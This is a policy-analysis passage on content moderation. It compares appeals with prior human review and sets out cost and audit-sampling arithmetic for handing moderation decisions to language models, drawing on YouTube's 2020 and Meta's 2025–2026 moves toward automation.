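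People with closed accounts have the most trouble getting independent review. They sent more than 5,000 eligible disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, which received enough material to decide fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those, but the cases for which platforms supplied evidence may differ from the rest. Hughes (2026), who runs the centre and so has an interest in the dispute, writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that it asks for the last post that led to a moderation decision, and that platforms usually can't or won't provide it. He told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational limitations" (*Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*). If a platform can't locate the post behind a permanent closure, its own reviewer probably can't check the closure properly either.

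Even a successful dispute may not restore an account, because these decisions don't bind the platform. The Dublin body also takes 65 days on average. It doesn't handle hacked accounts or alleged child abuse material, so someone in the EU with Rodney's problem couldn't use it.

### When an appeal can replace prior review

Appeals can replace human review before the action if the company can undo the action and corrects mistakes quickly, and if people lose little in the meantime. Enough of the people it wronged also have to appeal.

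Suppose software takes 1,000 actions, 100 of them unjustified, and reviewers decide wrongly in 10% of cases. One in ten of the users who deserved the penalty appeals. As in earlier examples, wrongly closing an account does harm equal to the cost of 2,000 reviews, and missing a violation does harm equal to the cost of 500. For posts, the figures are 20 for a wrongful removal and 50 for a missed violation. The harm from a wrongful account closure grows by 20 a day until it reaches 2,000. A post loses half its value in a week and all of it in 65 days. The table gives the total harm plus the cost of reviews, with the cost of one review as the unit.

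| Arrangement | 1,000 post removals | 1,000 account closures |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every case | 5,700 | 66,000 |
| Appeals only, half of innocent users appeal, one-week wait | 2,140 | 121,000 |
| Appeals only, all innocent users appeal, one-week wait | 1,740 | 37,000 |
| Appeals only, all innocent users appeal, 65-day wait | 2,640 | 142,000 |

For ordinary posts, appeals cost less than prior review in every row. Much of the difference comes from violating posts that prior reviewers would mistakenly leave up. If reviewers never made that mistake, prior review would cost 1,200, which is less than appeals. A company should therefore test its reviewers before assuming that appeals are enough.

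For account closures, appeals work better than prior review only if nearly all wrongly banned users appeal and the company answers quickly. With a one-week wait, at least 83% of them would have to appeal. With a 65-day wait, appeals do worse even if every one of them appeals. No platform has published the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and it would be hard to measure because a company doesn't know about most of the people it wronged.

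The table applies only if a successful appeal restores the whole account, so a company that relies on appeals should keep the account's data at least until every deadline to challenge the decision has passed.

Speed also depends on whether the company treats some losses, such as a lost livelihood, as urgent. It could ask about such losses in the appeal form, where users have a reason to mention them. Some users will exaggerate, but a false claim would only get them a faster answer.

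A temporary hold protects people who don't know how to appeal or don't expect anyone to listen, because users don't have to ask for a review. It takes about as much staff time as prior review.

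## Moving decisions from people to AI

Human review takes staff time whether it happens before or after an action, and companies are handing more of it to AI. They often claim that the AI also makes fewer mistakes. A company can test that claim before its users suffer the consequences if it hands over the work in stages and keeps enough reviewers to take the work back.

### A change in stages

Suppose reviewers at a platform decide which posts are hate speech, and the company wants a language model to take over. A careful change could go like this:

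1. The model judges every case at the same time as the reviewers. Nobody acts on its answers, and the reviewers can't see them. Engineers call this shadow mode.
2. Specialists decide the cases where the model and the reviewer disagree, without knowing which of them gave which answer. They also decide a random sample of the cases where the two agree.
3. The company compares the model's errors with the reviewers' errors in each category and language, counting wrongful removals separately from missed violations.
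4. The model goes live on a random 1% of cases. The company raises that share in steps as long as errors stay within limits it set beforehand.
5. Specialists keep auditing a random sample of the model's decisions. If errors pass a set level, the work goes back to reviewers.

The specialists need to see some cases where the model and the reviewers agree, because a model can learn the reviewers' mistakes. A model trained on past decisions might have cleared the Knin cartoon, as 40 moderators did, and checking only disagreements would then have missed it.

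Shadow mode, where the model makes decisions that don't take effect, can't show how users will respond. A spammer who finds wording that gets past the model will use it repeatedly, but he can't find it until the model's decisions are live. The cases the model decides live have to be chosen at random, because a model that starts with the easy ones will look better than it is.

The company can calculate a sensible error limit for returning the work to people. Suppose 5% of the reviewers' removals are wrong. If the model has the same error rate, a weekly audit of 1,000 removals should find about 50 errors, and chance alone will rarely push the count above 70. If the model's error rate doubles, the count will almost always pass 70, so 70 is a reasonable limit. A weekly audit is too slow for some failures, though. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta for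 "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). An alarm on the number of removals per hour might catch such a bug on the same day.

A company can't return moderation decisions to people if it has already ended the contracts of the reviewers who would make them. It should keep enough trained reviewers to take the work back until the model has run at full scale for some time, including through an election or a similar surge.

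Meta describes a process with several of these features, including phased testing, a comparison with its most experienced reviewers and continuous monitoring after launch. The description doesn't specify how accurate a model must be or at what error level people would take over again.

### Who should approve it

The person who approves the change shouldn't run the team that built the model or have a budget that depends on the savings. They need the authority to refuse, and they should sign a record of the model version, its instructions, the threshold, the test results and the level at which the work returns to people. If the change affects account closures or police reports, two people should approve it, because software will repeat the decision many times. Two people should approve additions to a matching bank for the same reason.

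Companies may be tempted to automate this approval too. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) describes internal documents in which Meta considered automating its risk reviews of product changes, even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and violent content. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Replacing human reviewers of violent content with a model should count as such an issue.

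Lowering a removal threshold should get as much scrutiny as introducing a new model, because it can do as much damage. Suppose software removes the 100,000 posts a day that score above 0.95, and 2% of them are innocent. An engineer lowers the threshold to 0.80 without changing the model, which has already passed its tests. This adds 50,000 removals a day, 12% of them innocent. Total removals rise by half, but wrongful removals rise from 2,000 a day to 8,000.

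With language models, the written instructions need testing as well. A company can, in an afternoon, change how the model treats every post by editing one paragraph of policy.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose specialists audit n account closures, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that any one case is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still give a clean sample one time in 20 satisfies:

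(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

| Audited cases, all clean | Error rate is probably below | Audit time at eight minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 40 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 400 hours |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 800 hours |
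| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 8,000 hours |

Under the cost rule, software could close an account only if the chance that its owner was innocent was below one in 2,000. It takes about 6,000 cases with no wrongful closures to show that even the average closure meets this standard. Closures that barely pass the threshold could still be much riskier than the average.

A model that wrongs one user in 2,000 would almost always fail this test, since 6,000 of its closures would contain three mistakes on average. A model would need a real error rate near one in 20,000 to have about a three in four chance of a sample with no mistakes. A sample with one mistake needs about 9,500 cases to support the same claim. The company should also set the sample size beforehand, because it will eventually get a clean sample if it keeps drawing new ones.

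The rule assumes that the auditors are always right. If they catch only half of the wrongful closures, the platform needs 12,000 apparently clean cases instead of 6,000. Each language also needs its own sample, because a clean sample in English is no evidence that the software works in Tamil. Ten languages would take 60,000 cases, and in some of them the platform may not close 6,000 accounts in a year. In those languages it can't show that the software is safe enough, and people should keep making the decision.

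### Fewer mistakes and more harm

A model can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still do more damage. In this invented example, a platform makes a million decisions a month, of which 1% are account closures, and every mistake is a wrongful action.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post removals | 990,000 | 49,800 | 43,100 |
| Account disablements | 10,000 | 200 | 400 |
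| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 43,500 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes, but it wrongly disables twice as many accounts. If each wrongly removed post counts as 20 units of harm and each wrongly disabled account as 2,000, as in earlier examples, total harm rises by 19%, from 1,396,000 to 1,662,000. If the AI decides only on posts and people still decide on accounts, total harm falls to 1,262,000, about 10% below the original level.

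An ordinary audit would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 2,000 decisions would include about 20 disablements, and on average fewer than one of those would be wrong, whether people or the AI made the decisions. To detect the doubled error rate reliably, the company would have to sample disablements separately and check about 1,100 decided by people and 1,100 decided by the AI.

### YouTube in 2020

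In March 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its reviewers home, leaving no time for a staged change. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove more videos without review and accept more wrongful removals. It chose the second option, and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

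| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

After YouTube shifted away from human moderators, reinstated videos rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%, so known mistakes grew faster than removals did. The real number of mistakes was probably higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. The counts of removals and appeals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the reinstatements from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

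YouTube's choice to remove videos it was less sure about also contributed to this. Before the pandemic, its reviewers had been clearing millions of videos a quarter that software had wrongly flagged, so taking those reviewers away was bound to let many such mistakes through.

To protect accounts from the change, YouTube in most cases gave no strikes for videos that software removed without human review. This made a run of mistakes less likely to lead to a creator losing the whole channel. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals. Tubefilter (2020) reports that Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times in September that the company was bringing more reviewers back. Automated moderation has improved a great deal since 2020, but YouTube's measures to limit the damage would still be useful.

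### Meta's limits on automation in 2025

In January 2025, Meta cut back its automatic enforcement. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that using software to look for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta still looked for illegal and severe violations itself but relied more on user reports for the rest.

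According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. It then turned off some of the systems that made the most errors, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved the number of enforcement mistakes in the United States.

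Violations didn't rise much by Meta's measure. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people saw on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The second increase is small in absolute terms, but it means users saw roughly 40% more violent content. Meta blamed a rise in sharing and, in part, its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

The halving doesn't by itself show that Meta became more accurate, because a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals at the same error rate. Meta removed less content in many policy areas that quarter. It also relaxed some rules in January, including rules about criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so the figures from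 before and after the change are harder to compare.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta first published a worldwide figure for the third quarter of 2025, when about one in ten of its removals were wrong. It also reported that wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1% would be at least 200 million wrongful removals.

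### Meta's move to language models in 2026

Meta had retreated from automation because its older software made too many mistakes, but in March 2026 it announced a return to automation with newer software. It said the transition would take a "few years" and that it would rely less on its thousands of outside contractors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

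In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of human review requests at Meta. The company aimed to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. People inside Meta said the change would save billions of dollars and was mainly meant to help pay for the company's huge investments in AI, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denied this and said it wanted better decisions.

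The Financial Times also reported employees' warnings that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts, that Meta was moving too quickly and that it had too few measures of how well the models performed. Meta rejected the criticism. It had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, in the middle of the rollout. Tests of Gemini may be a poor guide to how Muse Spark performs, so Meta would have needed to repeat them.

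Other employees told the Guardian in November that Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, leaving "skeleton teams", according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). They said that the AI often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble reaching anyone who could correct a mistake. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, adds that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

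These employees spoke anonymously, and people who fear for their jobs may judge a replacement harshly. They also know things that outsiders can't check. Some outside evidence is consistent with their account. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 514 cases of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that the cases don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. The group may also have received more reports because more people had heard of it.

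### What Meta's accuracy figures leave out

Meta's main reply to its critics is that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. No independent party has verified these figures. In the statements quoted in the press, Meta doesn't explain how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

It also matters which people Meta compared the AI with, because beating a contractor who has one minute per case is much easier than beating a specialist who has eight. The figures don't separate post removals from account closures either, so they could be accurate even if wrongful account closures doubled, as in the invented example above.

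A lower error rate can still mean more wronged users if the software acts more often. Suppose one in ten removals is wrong, and the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per removal, which lowers the error rate to 8.7%. If the AI also removes 20% more posts, wrongful removals rise by about 4%.

Meta reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. These results make the 13% average more puzzling, because if it includes areas that improved by 60%, others must have improved by less than 13% or become worse. The tests may have covered different models and periods, so this is only a reason to ask for the full results.

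In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's leaders (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and called for independent oversight of the transition. A table of error rates by language and type of action, with the number of cases behind each rate, would settle much of the dispute between Meta and its employees.

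### The best case for automation

A model can apply a written rule more consistently than thousands of people working in different offices under different supervisors. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) argues that language models also make rules faster to change. When a policy changes, people have to relabel an older classifier's training examples, which can take months, while a company using a language model only has to edit the policy text.

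Willner built a tool in about an hour to catch requests for sexualised images of real people. He hadn't tried it on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. He sells this kind of software, so he has a reason to be optimistic, but he acknowledges that vague policies don't work well and that performance in many languages is hard to test.

Even imperfect coverage of a language may be an improvement. Meta's older systems covered about 80 languages, and the company says its new ones cover those spoken by 98% of people online. Someone who receives threats in a language that no moderator reads has little protection. A model with a 15% error rate might be the best help available, provided the company measures that rate and limits what the model can do alone.

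Software is also fast enough to remove a video before it does any harm. Of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, 42% had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). If people had to review each video before removal, the platform could achieve that only by hiding every suspicious video until they had checked it.

The strongest argument for moving decisions to AI may be the welfare of human reviewers. Meta took down more than 20 million violent and graphic posts in the second quarter of 2025, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Viewing each one for 30 seconds would have exposed people to about 167,000 hours of injuries and killings. Nobody should have to do that if software can do it equally well. The reviewers who remain may see a higher proportion of the worst material, though, so they will need shorter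 shifts and more support.

### The best case for keeping people

Aswad and colleagues point out that models still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. People do too, but a local reviewer may know that a phrase became a joke yesterday. That advantage matters most in a fast-moving crisis, when mistakes do the most harm and the model may have the least information about what is happening.

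Rare but severe mistakes are a separate reason to keep human reviewers. As the sampling arithmetic shows, it is hard to prove that software makes few enough of these mistakes, and average performance is almost no guide to them. Meta seems to accept part of this argument, since it still has people make the final decision when users appeal the disabling of their accounts.

Automation could also make it easier to moderate for political ends. A company that wanted thousands of reviewers to treat one party's supporters more harshly would have to tell them to, and some would object or talk to a journalist. With a model, a few people could make the same change by editing its instructions. Some of the employees who spoke to the Guardian worried that opaque AI systems could hide contentious decisions. Meta says claims of political enforcement are baseless, and the employees' accounts don't prove otherwise.

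Human reviewers are a weak defence against political pressure. Meta still employed thousands of moderators when it made its rule changes of January 2025, which Platformer presents as an attempt to please Donald Trump. Reviewers are more useful as witnesses, because they know what the company told them to do. If a model replaces them, the company should keep every version of the instructions it gives the model and let an outside auditor read them.

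The last argument is that AI moderation still depends on people making decisions. YouTube described human review as necessary both to train its systems and to correct them. Meta trained its language models on reviewers' past decisions. If people stop making those decisions, there will be fewer new ones to learn from as slang and tactics change. Auditors can also lose their skill, and people who are worse than a model at a task tend to make its results worse when they intervene.

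Meta has been reducing several of the groups that do this kind of work. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 because software could handle routine reviews. RMIT reports that Meta ended a contract in Kenya in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 data labellers without work. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. If a model that misreads a joke also helps count the violations, the mistake may not appear in the company's figures.

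A company can keep the necessary expertise at modest cost. Its auditors should regularly judge ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, without first seeing the model's answer, so that they notice when normal behaviour on the platform changes. Auditing 6,000 cases a month at eight minutes each would take about five full-time people. Even fifty would be a small fraction of the thousands of contractors whose work Meta is handing to AI.
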